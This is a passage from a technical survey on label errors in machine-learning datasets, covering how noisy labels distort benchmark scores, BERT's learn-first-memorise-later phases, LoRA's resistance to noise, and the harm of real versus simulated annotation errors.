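| IMDB (test set) | Sentiment of film reviews | At least 2.9% | Northcutt and colleagues |
| Amazon Reviews | Star rating of a review | At least 3.9% | Northcutt and colleagues |
| PAWS | Whether two sentences mean the same | 6.2% | Nahum and colleagues |
| VitaminC | Checking claims against evidence | 8.1% | Nahum and colleagues |
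| RVL-CDIP | Type of document | 10.5% | Larson and Leach |
| BEGIN | Whether a chat reply fits its source | 21.2% | Nahum and colleagues |
| FOLIO (validation set) | English into logic | 42.5% | *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS* |
| BIRD Mini-Dev | Questions into SQL | 52.8% | Jin and colleagues |
| Spider 2.0-Snow | Questions into SQL | 62.8% | Jin and colleagues |

The rows are not strictly comparable. Jin and colleagues count a question with two possible readings as an error, even if the reference answer fits one of them. An earlier expert check of BIRD Mini-Dev found errors in 32.3% of the examples, so careful people can differ by 20 percentage points on the same data.

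New datasets often inherit errors from the ones they draw on. In *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, Land and Bikel (2026) used the responses of 114 models to about 21,000 questions to find those on which stronger models were less likely to match the official answer. A strong language model classified 95% of the 200 most suspicious official answers as wrong. Later benchmarks had copied some of these errors unchanged from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

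### What a noisy test set reports

Errors in test labels distort the scores themselves. Suppose a model's true accuracy is a, and a share e of the test labels is wrong, spread evenly over the k − 1 wrong classes regardless of the text. The model gets credit when it and the label are both right, which happens with probability a(1 − e). It also gets credit when it is wrong and the label happens to name the same wrong class, which happens with probability (1 − a) × e/(k − 1). So

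measured accuracy = a(1 − e) + (1 − a) × e/(k − 1)

With four classes and 20% of the test labels wrong, a model with a true accuracy of 90% scores 72.7%, and one with a true accuracy of 80% scores 65.3%. The better model still scores higher, but the gap shrinks from 10 points to 7.3. If each model is tested on its own random sample, telling them apart with the same certainty takes about three times as many test examples as it would with correct labels.

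The formula is linear in a, with slope 1 − ek/(k − 1). The models keep the same order as long as the slope is positive, which means e < (k − 1)/k. The same limit applies to uniform noise in training data. *Noisy Early Stopping for Noisy Labels* (2024) proves this and a converse, that only uniform noise preserves the order for every possible pair of models and every dataset. Early stopping on a large validation set with uniform noise will therefore usually stop at the right point.

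Label errors that depend on the text can reverse the ranking of two models. In the earlier example of 1,000 film reviews, 120 are sarcastic, and 100 of those have wrong labels. Model A classifies every review by its literal meaning and gets all the sarcastic ones wrong, so its true accuracy is 88%. But it matches the 100 wrong labels, so its measured accuracy is 98%. Model B classifies all the sarcastic reviews correctly but gets 50 plain ones wrong, for a true accuracy of 95%. It matches the labels on only 830 plain reviews and the 20 correctly labeled sarcastic ones, so its measured accuracy is 85%.

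Jin and colleagues found a similar effect on the BIRD leaderboard when they corrected 100 randomly chosen questions and rescored 16 systems on them. One system rose from 62% to 81% and from seventh place to first. The ranking on the uncorrected versions of these questions had a rank correlation of 0.85 with the ranking on the full set, but only 0.32 with the ranking on the corrected versions (1 means the same order and 0 means no relation). The choice of these 100 questions therefore explains little of the change in ranking.

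Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller found a milder effect on ImageNet. Correcting the labels barely changed the overall ranking of 34 image models. But on the mislabelled photographs alone, the model that ranked first by the original labels fell to 29th by the corrected ones, and the model that ranked last rose to first. This reversal may come partly from how they selected the photographs. They kept those where people agreed with one particular network's guess, which favours models that resemble that network.

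### Telling damage from chance

Even with clean test labels, experimenters have to separate the effect of noise from ordinary variation. Each method needs its own clean baseline, and the results should cover several noise levels, because a method unaffected by 10% noise may fail badly at 40%. It also matters whether the reported score is the best from training or the final one, since the two can differ widely under noise.

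Repeated runs show how much scores vary by chance. If the standard deviation between runs is 1.6 points, detecting a true one-point difference with 80% power takes about 40 runs per condition, and a three-point difference takes about five. The repeats should include the noisy conditions, with newly drawn label flips each time, because noise can increase the variation, as it did in Llama-2's sentiment runs at 40% noise.

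### A noise sweep on a small decision model

Khan and Misri's *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need*, published in November 2026, combines most of these measures. Their model, Laya, builds on ModernBERT, a newer BERT-style encoder, and has about 395 million parameters. It reads a message and a question with fixed options, such as which department should handle a customer's request, and gives each option a probability. A language model wrote 2,818 training rows and 1,065 test items. The same language model then answered each question without seeing the intended answer, and Khan and Misri kept only the rows where its answer matched the intended one.

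Laya answered 69.4% of the test items correctly before fine-tuning and 86.9% after fine-tuning on all the clean rows. The table shows the results of training on corrupted labels. The two columns of changed decisions give the share of test items that went from right to wrong, or from wrong to right, compared with a clean run. The last column gives results for a simple classifier that counts words and letter sequences.

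| Training labels | Laya's accuracy | Change (points) | Right to wrong | Wrong to right | Confidence minus accuracy (points) | Word-count classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 86.9% | – | – | – | +6.6 | 85.9% |
| 10% uniform | 86.7% | −0.2 | 3.7% | 3.5% | −4.6 | 82.8% |
| 20% uniform | 83.5% | −3.4 | 6.4% | 3.0% | −12.3 | 79.1% |
| 40% uniform | 78.1% | −8.7 | 11.9% | 3.2% | −24.3 | 66.4% |
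| 20% confusable-pair | 79.4% | −7.4 | 10.0% | 2.6% | −7.2 | 75.8% |

The two classifiers perform almost equally well on clean labels, but at 40% uniform noise the simple one loses 19.5 points and Laya loses 8.7. Laya loses more than twice as many points under confusable-pair noise as under uniform noise at the same rate.

Because every model answered the same test items, Khan and Misri could use McNemar's test, which looks only at the items where one model is right and the other wrong. With 10% uniform noise, 39 items went from right to wrong and 37 went the other way. If noise had no effect, a split at least this uneven would occur 91% of the time. With 20% noise, the split was 68 to 32, and one at least that uneven would occur by chance less than 0.1% of the time.

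Pairing also narrows the confidence interval. At 10% noise, the measured change is −0.2 points, with an interval from −1.7 to +1.4. Treating the two scores as independent would widen it to about 2.9 points either way. The paired interval still includes a loss of more than a point, so the result does not show that 10% noise is harmless.

Two models trained on clean labels with different seeds disagreed on 9.5% of the test items. A model trained with 10% uniform noise disagreed with a clean one on 8.1%, no more than a new seed would cause. A model trained with 40% noise disagreed on 17.7%.

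Noise changed the model's confidence sooner than its accuracy. A well-calibrated model is right about 80% of the time when it gives its answer a probability of 80%. The clean models were overconfident by 6.6 points, and all the noisy ones were underconfident. Average confidence was about 82%, 71% and 54% at 10%, 20% and 40% uniform noise. This is six to nine points below 1 − η, where η is the noise rate, which is the confidence that minimises the loss when the right answers are otherwise certain. Part of the effect arises because Laya's training program adjusts the model's probabilities on a held-back share of the training rows, which also contained wrong labels.

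Expected calibration error, the usual summary, does not show this reversal. It sorts predictions into bins by confidence and averages the absolute gap between confidence and accuracy across the bins. It was 7.0% for the clean models, which were overconfident, and 6.4% for the models at 10% noise, which were underconfident.

### Noisy rows or fewer rows

Khan and Misri also trained Laya on smaller clean sets and fitted a curve of accuracy against the number of rows. By that curve, the 2,818 rows with 20% uniform noise gave the same accuracy as about 1,098 clean rows, and those with 20% confusable-pair noise the same as about 455. A labeller who makes 20% random errors would therefore be worth using only if a perfect one charged more than about 2.6 times as much per row. For a labeller who confuses similar options, the ratio would have to be more than six. These ratios are rough because they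 rest on single runs and on a curve that levels off at 99.9% accuracy, which is implausible given the doubtful labels in the test set.

With half the rows, 20% uniform noise lowered accuracy by 5.6 points instead of 3.4, as expected if more data helps the right labels outweigh the wrong ones. Most of the harm seems to come from the wrong rows themselves rather than from having fewer correct ones. The full set with 20% uniform noise still contained 2,270 correct rows, and Laya scored 87.0% with only 2,108 clean ones, so deleting the wrong rows would probably have recovered the whole loss. Rolnick and colleagues found the opposite on images, where losing correct examples hurt more than adding wrong ones. The difference may arise because Laya's accuracy had almost stopped rising by 2,108 rows.

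To relate injected noise to actual labelling errors, Khan and Misri had a language model from a different family answer all the test items. It disagreed with the recorded labels on 37 of them, or 3.5%. Laya was wrong on 39.9% of these and on 12.2% of the rest. Interpolating linearly between the clean and noisy runs, they estimate that this level of noise would lower the score by 0.1 points if uniform and 1.3 points if confusable-pair.

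The disagreements lie somewhere between these two types. In 33 of them the question offered named options, and the second model chose the confusable partner in 16 (48%), compared with the 27% expected from choosing a wrong option at random. To get the count of 16, Khan and Misri left each item out when they worked out its partner. Still, 3.5% is not a reliable noise level, because the second model makes mistakes of its own and may share others with the model that wrote the labels.

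The results are limited because each noisy condition was run only once, and there was time for only 15 of the 35 planned training runs. The four clean runs on the full set differed by just 0.1 points, but clean runs on a fifth of the rows differed by 2.3 points, and the variation between noisy runs is unknown. Using the test items to choose the confusable partners also biases the results.

The same language model generated the test items and the training rows, and Khan and Misri removed only exact duplicates. New messages from real customers would probably be harder and more varied. Khan and Misri also did not measure how well Laya fitted the corrupted rows, and Laya trained for only four passes over the data. The sweep therefore cannot show whether Laya lost accuracy by memorising wrong labels or by learning a less certain version of the right pattern.

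## Learning the clean pattern first and the wrong labels later

The harm from wrong labels depends partly on how long training lasts. When the errors are random, a fine-tuned language model usually learns the task first and memorises the mistakes later. If training stops after three passes over the data, the model may be almost unharmed, but after twenty passes it has learned many of the errors. This order of learning is the main explanation for why fine-tuned models often resist random label noise.

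### Three phases in BERT

Tänzer, Ruder and Rei (2022), in *Memorisation versus Generalisation in Pre-trained Language Models*, followed BERT through fine-tuning one epoch (one pass over the training set) at a time. The task was named entity recognition, in which the model decides for each token whether it belongs to the name of a person, a place, an organisation or something else, or to no name at all. They used a collection of news articles, CoNLL03, and one of biomedical texts, JNLPBA. They permuted between 0% and 50% of the training labels at random and tracked the model's scores on the training and validation sets. They saw three phases:

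1. Fitting: the training and validation scores both rise quickly.
2. Settling: both scores stay level. On the corrupted tokens the model predicts the recorded wrong label even less often than random guessing would.
3. Memorisation: the training score climbs again as the model learns the corrupted labels, and the validation score falls.

With 30% noise, the validation score in the settling phase was only 0.9% lower than without noise. The phase became shorter as the noise level rose. Without noise, the validation score never fell, however long training went on.

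The gradients explain most of this. Texts with the same correct label share features, so their labels push the parameters in similar directions, while random wrong labels push in conflicting directions and largely cancel out. Once the model has learned the shared features, it can lower the loss further only by memorising the wrong labels, which is slow because the errors have no pattern. In the third phase, accuracy on the corrupted tokens rose in steps, which Tänzer and colleagues take as a sign that the model improved only by seeing the same examples again.

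### Finding wrong labels by their loss

During the settling phase the model still predicts the right class for a mislabelled example, so the example has a high loss. Tänzer and colleagues used this to detect wrong labels. They recorded the loss of every training example after four epochs and chose the threshold that best split the losses into two compact groups. The detector's F1 score was 94.0% at 10% noise and 97.9% at 50%. At 10% noise it found 95.9% of the wrong labels, and 92.2% of the labels it flagged were wrong. In a set of 1,000 labels with 100 errors, it would catch about 96 errors and wrongly flag about eight correct labels.

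The detector needs no clean validation set and no estimate of the noise level, but it has to run before the model starts memorising wrong labels. A few mislabelled examples already had low losses after four epochs, probably because BERT had memorised them.

### What pre-training contributes

A BERT model with random starting weights scored lower overall and had no settling phase. Its accuracy on the corrupted labels rose throughout training. RoBERTa and DeBERTa, two other pre-trained encoders, went through the same phases as pre-trained BERT, and RoBERTa was the most resistant to noise. Tänzer and colleagues therefore credit pre-training with most of the effect. But a pre-trained image network began to memorise wrong labels at once when they fine-tuned it on CIFAR-10.

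This pattern can also appear without pre-training. In *Reason to Rote*, Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) trained small generative models from scratch on 40,000 four-digit additions, replacing 5% of the answers with numbers that were wrong in every digit. By step 4,000 the model gave the right answer to nearly all the mislabelled sums, although it had never seen those answers. After step 5,000 it switched to the wrong answers in its training data, yet it still solved new sums almost perfectly. Results were similar when 2% or 10% of the answers were wrong.

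The model still computed the right answer after it had memorised the wrong one. Using the logit lens on the mislabelled sums, Du and colleagues found the correct first digit at a middle layer about 50% of the time and the recorded wrong digit about 10% of the time. The wrong digit overtook the correct one only in the last layer. This helps explain why memorising a few errors need not damage the general rule, though they expect the rule to break down at higher noise levels.

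Neural networks do not always learn the clean pattern first. In *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence*, Liu and Lu (2026) trained two-layer networks to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 113, using the whole training set for each update. In the first epochs, the networks fitted the wrong labels faster than the right ones, and a three-layer network did the same on MNIST. Liu and Lu suggest that a wrong label can produce a larger gradient per example, as in the earlier calculation where one flipped label outweighed eighteen correct ones. Their result may not carry over to fine-tuning, which normally uses small batches and starts from pre-trained weights.

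In the same study, a network trained with 80% wrong labels still contained the correct rule. When Liu and Lu kept only the strongest frequency in each neuron's weights, test accuracy became nearly perfect. *Generalisation First, Memorisation Second?* (2024) examined 12 natural-language classification tasks and found that memorisation is gradual and differs from task to task, so the three phases are probably less distinct on some tasks than they were for BERT on entity recognition.

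### Rare classes look like noise

The tendency that protects BERT from random errors also makes it slow to learn anything rare. Tänzer and colleagues kept only 5 to 95 of the sentences that contained place names in the CoNLL03 training set. BERT needed about 25 such sentences before it predicted any place names, and its score levelled off at around 100. On the biomedical texts, it needed almost 50 examples before it began predicting the rare class. Its training score on the rare class stayed high while its validation score fell, so it had memorised the few examples without learning to recognise new ones.

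Any method that removes examples with a high loss may also discard correct examples of a rare class. Early in training, ten such examples may look much like ten random errors.

Tänzer and colleagues reduced the problem by changing how BERT assigns classes. Their ProtoBERT averages the vectors of each class's examples and gives a new token the class with the nearest average. When the training data had 15 sentences containing place names, ProtoBERT scored 40 F1 points higher than ordinary BERT on place names. On the full datasets, the two performed about equally well.

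### Peak score and final score

Two experimenters can train the same model on the same noisy data and disagree about its robustness because they stopped at different times. The peak score is the highest score on clean data at any point in training. The final score is the score when training ends, or the average over the last few epochs. The gap between them measures how much the score drops when training continues past the model's best point.

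The gap between peak and final accuracy can be very large. Kim, Kim and Lee (2024), in *Towards Robust and Generalized Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning for Noisy Label Learning*, fine-tuned BERT for 20 epochs on TREC, a collection of questions sorted by type, with 60% uniform noise. Its accuracy peaked at 90.2% but averaged 55.9% over the last few epochs, so BERT is robust to heavy noise only if judged by its peak score.

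A developer who uses early stopping would get an accuracy between the peak and the final score, depending on the quality of the validation labels. The peak appears to be the best accuracy on the test set itself, which nobody can know in advance, and the final score applies only if the developer never checks for overfitting.

### Fine-tuning for only a few epochs

Developers usually fine-tune generative models for one to three epochs. In a single epoch, the model trains on each example once, so memorizing a wrong answer cannot lower its training loss on a later pass. The training loss is then a fair estimate of the model's loss on new data from the same noisy source, and the majority argument applies more directly.

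In *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning*, seven of the nine combinations of model and task ran for two or three epochs. Even so, Qwen2 did little better than guessing on sentiment when 40% of the labels were wrong. A short run limits memorisation, but it doesn't help if the right label outnumbers any wrong label by too little for the model to learn the task reliably.

Some fine-tuning runs are long. *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) studied Olmo3-7B, a seven-billion-parameter model, fine-tuned on long worked solutions. After 16 epochs, the model had memorised its training set almost perfectly, whether it had 200 examples or 3,200. Its scores on reasoning tests kept rising until it was close to full memorisation, although its validation loss rose too. This recipe trains a model well into the memorisation phase, so the model will probably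 memorise any wrong solutions in the data along with the right ones.

A low learning rate delays memorisation but does not prevent it. In *Unveiling Over-Memorization in Finetuning LLMs for Reasoning Tasks* (2025), a model trained at a learning rate of 0.00002 still had low perplexity on the test answers after ten epochs. After twenty, perplexity had risen to 16, about the same as with a rate ten times higher. Test accuracy stayed above 70%, so accuracy alone would not have revealed the change.

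*Early Detection and Reduction of Memorisation for Domain Adaptation and Instruction Tuning* (2025) looked for a warning sign of word-for-word memorisation by measuring how many short word sequences from its training examples a model reproduced after each of eight epochs. This partial memorisation was usually above average in the epochs before the model could recite an example word for word. In the smallest model, with 1.4 billion parameters, partial memorisation decreased for examples memorised late in training. Both 2025 studies examined how models memorise training text in general, so they are only indirectly relevant to wrong labels.

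### Whether LoRA resists noise better

LoRA trains far fewer parameters than full fine-tuning, so it may be less able to memorize individual wrong labels. The best direct evidence comes from Kim and colleagues, who compared the two methods on BERT with 20%, 40% and 60% uniform label noise. They applied LoRA at rank 4 to the query and value matrices in each attention layer, which amounts to 0.11% of the model's parameters. They used SST-5, which has film-review sentences labelled with five levels of sentiment, and BANKING77, which has bank customers' messages in 77 classes. When trained on clean data, the two methods scored almost the same, about 53.5% on SST-5 and 93% on BANKING77. The table gives their accuracy when trained on noisy data, in per cent.

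| Dataset and noise level | Peak, full fine-tuning | Peak, LoRA | Final, full fine-tuning | Final, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-5, 20% | 51.3 | 52.0 | 47.0 | 49.5 |
| SST-5, 40% | 50.6 | 50.2 | 42.9 | 47.5 |
| SST-5, 60% | 47.9 | 48.2 | 35.5 | 46.1 |
| BANKING77, 20% | 88.8 | 89.2 | 83.4 | 88.3 |
| BANKING77, 40% | 84.3 | 86.8 | 72.6 | 85.8 |
| BANKING77, 60% | 78.2 | 81.9 | 58.5 | 77.5 |

At 60% noise, LoRA's final accuracy was higher by 10.6 points on SST-5 and 19 points on BANKING77, but its peak accuracy was higher by only 0.3 and 3.7 points. Most of LoRA's advantage therefore comes from losing accuracy more slowly after its peak, so a developer who can use a good validation set to stop training near the peak would gain much less from it.

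LoRA's advantage over full fine-tuning also shrank when the label errors depended on the text. Kim and colleagues built this instance-dependent noise by flipping labels mostly where a classifier gave two classes similar probabilities. At 60% noise of this kind on SST-5, final accuracy was 39.8% for LoRA and 38.9% for full fine-tuning. These errors have a pattern, which a small adapter can also learn.

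LoRA also learned the correctly labeled examples less well when mislabeled ones were present. Kim and colleagues' remedy, CleaR, uses each example's loss to estimate how likely its label is to be correct. The more likely the label is to be correct, the more of the model's layers use their adapters for that example. At 60% noise on BANKING77, CleaR raised LoRA's final accuracy from 77.5% to 83.5%.

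### A bound on what LoRA can memorise

Steele (2026), in *Why LoRA Resists Label Noise*, offers a theory of this resistance in three theorems. One of them counts the independent numbers in a LoRA update. For a frozen matrix with d rows and k columns, B and A together have r(d + k) entries at rank r. But r² of these are redundant, because multiplying B by any invertible r × r matrix and A by its inverse leaves the product BA unchanged. The update therefore has

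r(d + k) − r² = r(d + k − r)

degrees of freedom. If there are more training examples than this, the theorem states, some way of labelling them exists that no rank-r update can fit. For a 768 by 768 matrix at rank 8, the limit is 8 × (768 + 768 − 8) = 12,224 examples.

The theorem assumes that the inputs have no special linear relationships and that each example imposes an independent condition on the update. Steele notes that classification is less demanding, since the right class only has to score highest, and treats the bound as qualitative in that case.

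The theorem shows that a low-rank adapter cannot memorise every labelling, but not that it will ignore the noise in a particular dataset. With 20,000 examples and four classes there are 4²⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible labellings, and the theorem guarantees only that there is at least one that the adapter cannot fit, which may not be the labelling in the dataset. The theorem also does not determine which examples the adapter will fail to fit, so an adapter with too little capacity could fit some wrong labels and miss some right ones. Kim and colleagues did find that LoRA learned correct examples less well under noise. The reason to expect an adapter to favour the right labels is that they share a pattern, and this applies to full fine-tuning too. If the wrong labels also share a pattern, such as "any article that mentions Paris is world news", a low-rank update may learn it easily.

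The bound also applies to a single matrix, while LoRA usually adapts many. *The Expressive Power of Low-Rank Adaptation* (2023) proved that, under mild conditions, low-rank adapters throughout a frozen network can make it match another network exactly. A limit on each matrix therefore does not restrict the whole model to the same degree.

Another theorem concerns the best rank. It assumes squared loss, and that the error of the best rank-r approximation shrinks as r^(−2α), where α measures how easily the task compresses. The best rank is then proportional to

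(n / (d(1 + η)))^(1/(2α + 1))

for n examples at noise level η. Steele concludes that developers should use a lower rank when they suspect noise, but the formula implies only a small change. With α = 1, going from no noise to 40% lowers the best rank by about 11%, or from 8 to 7.

According to the remaining theorem, LoRA learns clean patterns first and starts to memorise noise around a time proportional to ln(1/η). By this formula, memorisation begins about 2.5 times sooner at 40% noise than at 10%, which agrees with BERT's shorter settling phase. The proof assumes that the model stays close to its starting point, that wrong labels produce gradients in scattered directions, and that the main directions in the clean gradients have clearly different strengths. It also treats noise as growing at the rate of the weakest clean direction, although it gives noise a much smaller strength elsewhere,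 so the formula is closer to a heuristic than a derivation. The timing argument is also not specific to low rank.

Steele's experiments support part of the theory. On AG News, a set of news articles on four topics, adapters of rank 2 and 4 could not fit all the noisy labels after 50 epochs, while those of rank 32 and 64 nearly could, even at 40% noise. But Steele left a comparison with full fine-tuning to future work and relied on *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (2024) for the claim that LoRA is more robust. *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* measures how well models keep earlier abilities after fine-tuning, rather than how well they resist wrong labels. After instruction tuning on code, for example, a model scored 0.509 on earlier abilities with LoRA and 0.414 with full fine-tuning.

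### How much an adapter actually stores

In *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, Tan, Du and Feng (2026) measured capacity directly by training adapters to reproduce sequences of 64 random tokens. Each sequence carried 704 bits of information. Random sequences have no pattern, so any improvement over chance must come from stored information. On a model with 2.2 million parameters, LoRA stored 2.0 to 3.4 bits per trained parameter, depending on rank and placement, and full fine-tuning stored 3.95.

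Lack of room in the adapters can't explain why LoRA resisted the label noise on SST-5 in Kim and colleagues' experiments. SST-5 has about 8,500 training sentences, and recording an arbitrary choice among five labels takes at most 2.3 bits, so all the labels together need about 20,000 bits. The adapters had roughly 120,000 parameters, enough for about 240,000 bits at 2 bits each. LoRA more likely memorised the wrong labels too slowly for 20 epochs to be enough.

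On larger datasets, an adapter's capacity may limit how much label noise it can fit. AG News has 120,000 training articles, whose labels take at most 240,000 bits to store. Steele adapted 12 matrices, and at 2 bits per parameter the adapters would hold about 147,000 bits at rank 4 and 1.2 million at rank 32. If he trained on the full set, this is consistent with which ranks could fit the noise and which could not. The estimate is rough because the 2-bit figure comes from Tan and colleagues, who trained small models for up to 256,000 steps, and an ordinary run would store less.

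Where adapters are placed also affects how much they can store. Adapters on the feed-forward layers, which process each token separately, stored about 1.5 times as much per parameter as adapters of similar size on the attention layers. In the half-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, they stored more than four times as much. Kim and colleagues and Steele both adapted only attention layers, so their results may overstate how well a LoRA set-up that adapts every layer resists label noise.

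Tan and colleagues also planted random secrets in the answers of a training task. Like wrong labels, these secrets cannot be predicted by a rule. Supervised fine-tuning with LoRA stored 92% of the information in two-digit secrets and 60% in eight-digit ones. A low-rank adapter can therefore memorise arbitrary answers while it learns an ordinary task.

In the GPT-2 ablation in *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning*, LoRA and full fine-tuning scored almost the same with 40% of labels flipped. GPT-2 trained for only three epochs, which may have been too few for a difference in the speed of memorisation to show. In Kim and colleagues' experiments on BERT, LoRA's advantage appeared mostly in the final scores after 20 epochs. They tested only encoders, so whether LoRA keeps its late advantage in a large generative model that trains for many epochs is still an open question.

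## Errors made by people, rules and language models

Most of the robustness results so far come from labels that a program flipped at random. BERT copes well with these because it learns the task first and memorises the mistakes later, so a developer who stops training in time loses little accuracy. Mistakes made by people, labelling rules and language models are less random. In several studies, BERT-style models mostly tolerated these errors less well than random ones.

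### BERT on flipped labels and on rule-made labels

In *Is BERT Robust to Label Noise?*, Zhu and colleagues flipped labels in two English datasets, AG News and the IMDB film reviews. They also used news headlines in Yorùbá and Hausa whose training labels were assigned by rules, a form of weak supervision. The rule for the class "Africa", for example, searched for the names of African countries and their capitals. Compared with the labels people had given the same headlines, 33.3% of the Yorùbá labels and 50.4% of the Hausa labels were wrong.

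The table gives percentage accuracy on clean test sets. "Stopped early" means that the researchers kept the version that scored best on a validation set as noisy as the training set. "Trained to the end" means that they trained until the training loss stopped falling.

| Training set | Wrong labels | Clean labels | Noisy labels, stopped early | Noisy labels, trained to the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
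| AG News | 40%, uniform | 94.4 | 92.4 | 84.5 |
| AG News | 70%, uniform | 94.4 | 85.5 | 43.8 |
| IMDB | 40%, flipped | 94.0 | 85.9 | 65.1 |
| IMDB | 45%, flipped | 94.0 | 80.1 | 59.0 |
| Yorùbá headlines | 33%, rules | 74.5 | 64.7 | 63.9 |
| Hausa headlines | 50%, rules | 83.6 | 47.0 | 47.0 |

BERT's score fell by 8.9 points on AG News when 70% of the labels were wrong, and by 36.6 points on the Hausa headlines at a lower noise level. Early stopping raised the score by almost 42 points on AG News at 70% noise but did not improve it on Hausa, which suggests that BERT's predictions on Hausa never became more accurate than its training labels.

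Zhu and colleagues also tried four methods for handling noise. They gave two of them the true transition matrix and the true noise level, which no real project would have. The largest gain was 4 points, on AG News with 45% single-flip noise. On Hausa, all four did worse than plain BERT. Co-Teaching, the two-network filter, scored 31.7%, about 15 points below BERT.

Zhu and colleagues' loss measurements may explain this. They recorded each training example's loss at the point where early stopping ended the run and measured how well it separated wrong labels from right ones. They used AUC (area under the curve), the chance that a randomly chosen wrong label has a higher loss than a randomly chosen right one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The AUC was 0.96 for AG News at 70% noise, 0.77 for Yorùbá and 0.65 for Hausa. In the last two, BERT was fitting the rules' mistakes nearly as fast as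 their correct labels.

Differences in dataset size, text length and model seriously confound this comparison. AG News has 108,000 training articles averaging 44 words, while the Hausa set has 2,045 headlines averaging ten. Even at 70% noise, AG News has about 32,000 correct labels, and the noisy Hausa set has about 1,000. The Hausa and Yorùbá runs also used a different model, multilingual BERT. Random flips do more harm in small datasets, so some of the 36.6 points might have disappeared with more headlines. The paper doesn't include the obvious control, which is to flip half of the clean Hausa labels at random.

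Wrong labels also outnumber right ones in the Hausa class "nigeria", according to the noise matrix in Zhu and colleagues' appendix. The majority argument therefore fails for that class, and randomly chosen errors with the same matrix would have misled BERT too. The Hausa result shows that this dataset is hard to learn from, but not how much of the difficulty comes from the errors being real rather than random.

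### Real and simulated errors on the same texts

A cleaner test keeps the texts, the model and the noise level fixed and changes only the kind of error. *AlleNoise* (Rączkowska, Osowska-Kurczab and colleagues, 2024) did this with 502,310 product titles in 5,692 categories from the online marketplace Allegro. About 15% of the products were in the wrong category, and customers' complaints or the company's staff had supplied the correct one. The researchers could therefore train on the real mistakes, or restore the correct labels and inject 15% simulated errors.

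The accuracy of XLM-RoBERTa, a multilingual version of RoBERTa, fell from 74.9% on clean labels to 72.0% with uniform noise, 70.8% when the flips followed the confusions of a trained classifier, and 63.7% with the real errors. Some noise-handling methods recovered about 1.3 points under simulated noise, but none helped noticeably with the real errors, and three lowered accuracy by 2 to 4.6 points.

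The gap may be somewhat too large. Rączkowska and colleagues took the correctly labelled products from the most popular items in each category, because the company's experts check those. The mislabelled products did not have to be popular. Their titles may therefore differ from the others for reasons unrelated to how people make mistakes, which would make the errors easier for a model to learn.

Merdjanovska, Aynetdinov and Akbik (2024), in *NOISEBENCH*, compared six sources of real error on the same 5,885 sentences from CoNLL03, the news collection used in the BERT memorisation experiments. The task was again named entity recognition. The labels came from:

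- the dataset's original expert annotators;
- crowd workers, with a majority vote for each word;
- the same crowd workers, but taking the correct label whenever at least one of them had given it;
- matching against knowledge bases such as Wikidata;
- a vote among 16 rules, word lists and existing models;
- GPT-3.5.

For each source, Merdjanovska and colleagues made two simulated versions, one with uniform noise at about the same level as the real noise and one with class-dependent noise. The class-dependent version used a transition matrix copied from the real errors, so each class was mislabelled as each other class about as often as by the real labeller, but the words to mislabel were chosen at random. They fine-tuned a large XLM-RoBERTa model on each version for ten epochs. Scores are F1 on clean test sentences, and training on clean labels gave 94.0.

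| Source of labels | Noise level | Real errors | Class-dependent noise with the same matrix | Uniform noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 5.5% | 89.8 | 93.7 | 93.8 |
| Crowd, best available label | 15.3% | 86.7 | 88.9 | 92.8 |
| Knowledge bases | 31.3% | 70.8 | 74.5 | 90.0 |
| Crowd, majority vote | 36.6% | 70.5 | 72.4 | 88.4 |
| Rules and other models | 40.4% | 65.9 | 63.1 | 91.7 |
| GPT-3.5 | 45.6% | 62.6 | 68.6 | 89.7 |

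The noise level in this table is 100 minus the F1 score of the training labels against the correct ones. The score is calculated over whole names, and most words in a news article are not part of a name, so the noise level is much higher than the share of mislabeled words.

Models trained on real errors scored 2.5 points lower on average than those trained on class-dependent noise, and about 17 points lower than those trained on uniform noise. Most of the 17-point gap on this task therefore comes from which classes the labellers confused, and a much smaller part from which sentences they mislabelled. The effect of which sentences they mislabelled is probably larger than 2.5 points, because the class-dependent training sets contained more noise than the real ones (32% on average, against 29%).

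*AlleNoise* seems to show the opposite, since flipping labels according to a classifier's confusions did little more harm than flipping them uniformly. But the transition matrices in *NoiseBench* came from the labellers' own mistakes, and a matrix estimated from a model may miss most of what makes real errors harmful.

Labels from rules and other models are the exception. Models trained on their real errors score 2.8 points higher than models trained on the simulated version. One possible reason is that a rule tends to consistently get some names wrong and others right, so a model can still learn the names the rule gets right. Simulated noise with the same matrix spreads the errors over every name in the class, so if most of a class's labels are wrong, the model learns the wrong answer for all of its names.

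### How a model learns an error as a rule

Suppose a rule gives the label "Nigeria" to every headline that contains the word, and 40 out of 100 such headlines are really about politics. The word then predicts the recorded label perfectly, so a model trained on these labels can fit the 40 mistakes with the same feature that fits the other 60 labels. Random flips share no such feature, so the model has to memorise them one by one.

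The training curves in *NoiseBench* fit this explanation. Merdjanovska and colleagues extended training to 100 epochs and compared the model's predictions on the training sentences with both the recorded and the correct labels. With simulated noise, the predictions agreed better with the correct labels for the first epochs, as in the earlier experiments with BERT, whereas with real errors they agreed better with the recorded labels from the start. A smaller model showed the same pattern, as did a model that started from random weights in a test on one of the crowd-labelled sets.

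The models also repeated the learned errors on new texts. For the model trained on clean labels, missed names made up 14% of mistakes on the test set. In the labels from knowledge bases, missed names made up 65% of the errors, and the model trained on those labels had almost the same error profile, with missed names also making up 65% of its mistakes. Models trained on several of the noisy sets also labelled organisations as places, which the model trained on clean labels did not do.

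### Noise built from annotators' disagreements

Chong, Hong and Manning (2022), in *Detecting Label Errors by using Pre-Trained Language Models*, looked for errors that behave like human ones but come in adjustable amounts. Many datasets keep the answers of several annotators for each item, and an answer that the final label overruled is a mistake that a person really made. They used these answers in three ways:

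- Dissenting label: replace final labels, chosen at random, with an answer from an annotator who disagreed. This imitates imperfect quality control.
- Dissenting worker: pick one annotator and restore every answer on which that person differed from the final label, then pick another, until the noise reaches the chosen level. This imitates annotators who misunderstood the guidelines in a consistent way.
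- Crowd majority: where experts and a crowd have both labelled the data, use the crowd's majority answer in place of the experts'. This keeps only the mistakes that most people make.

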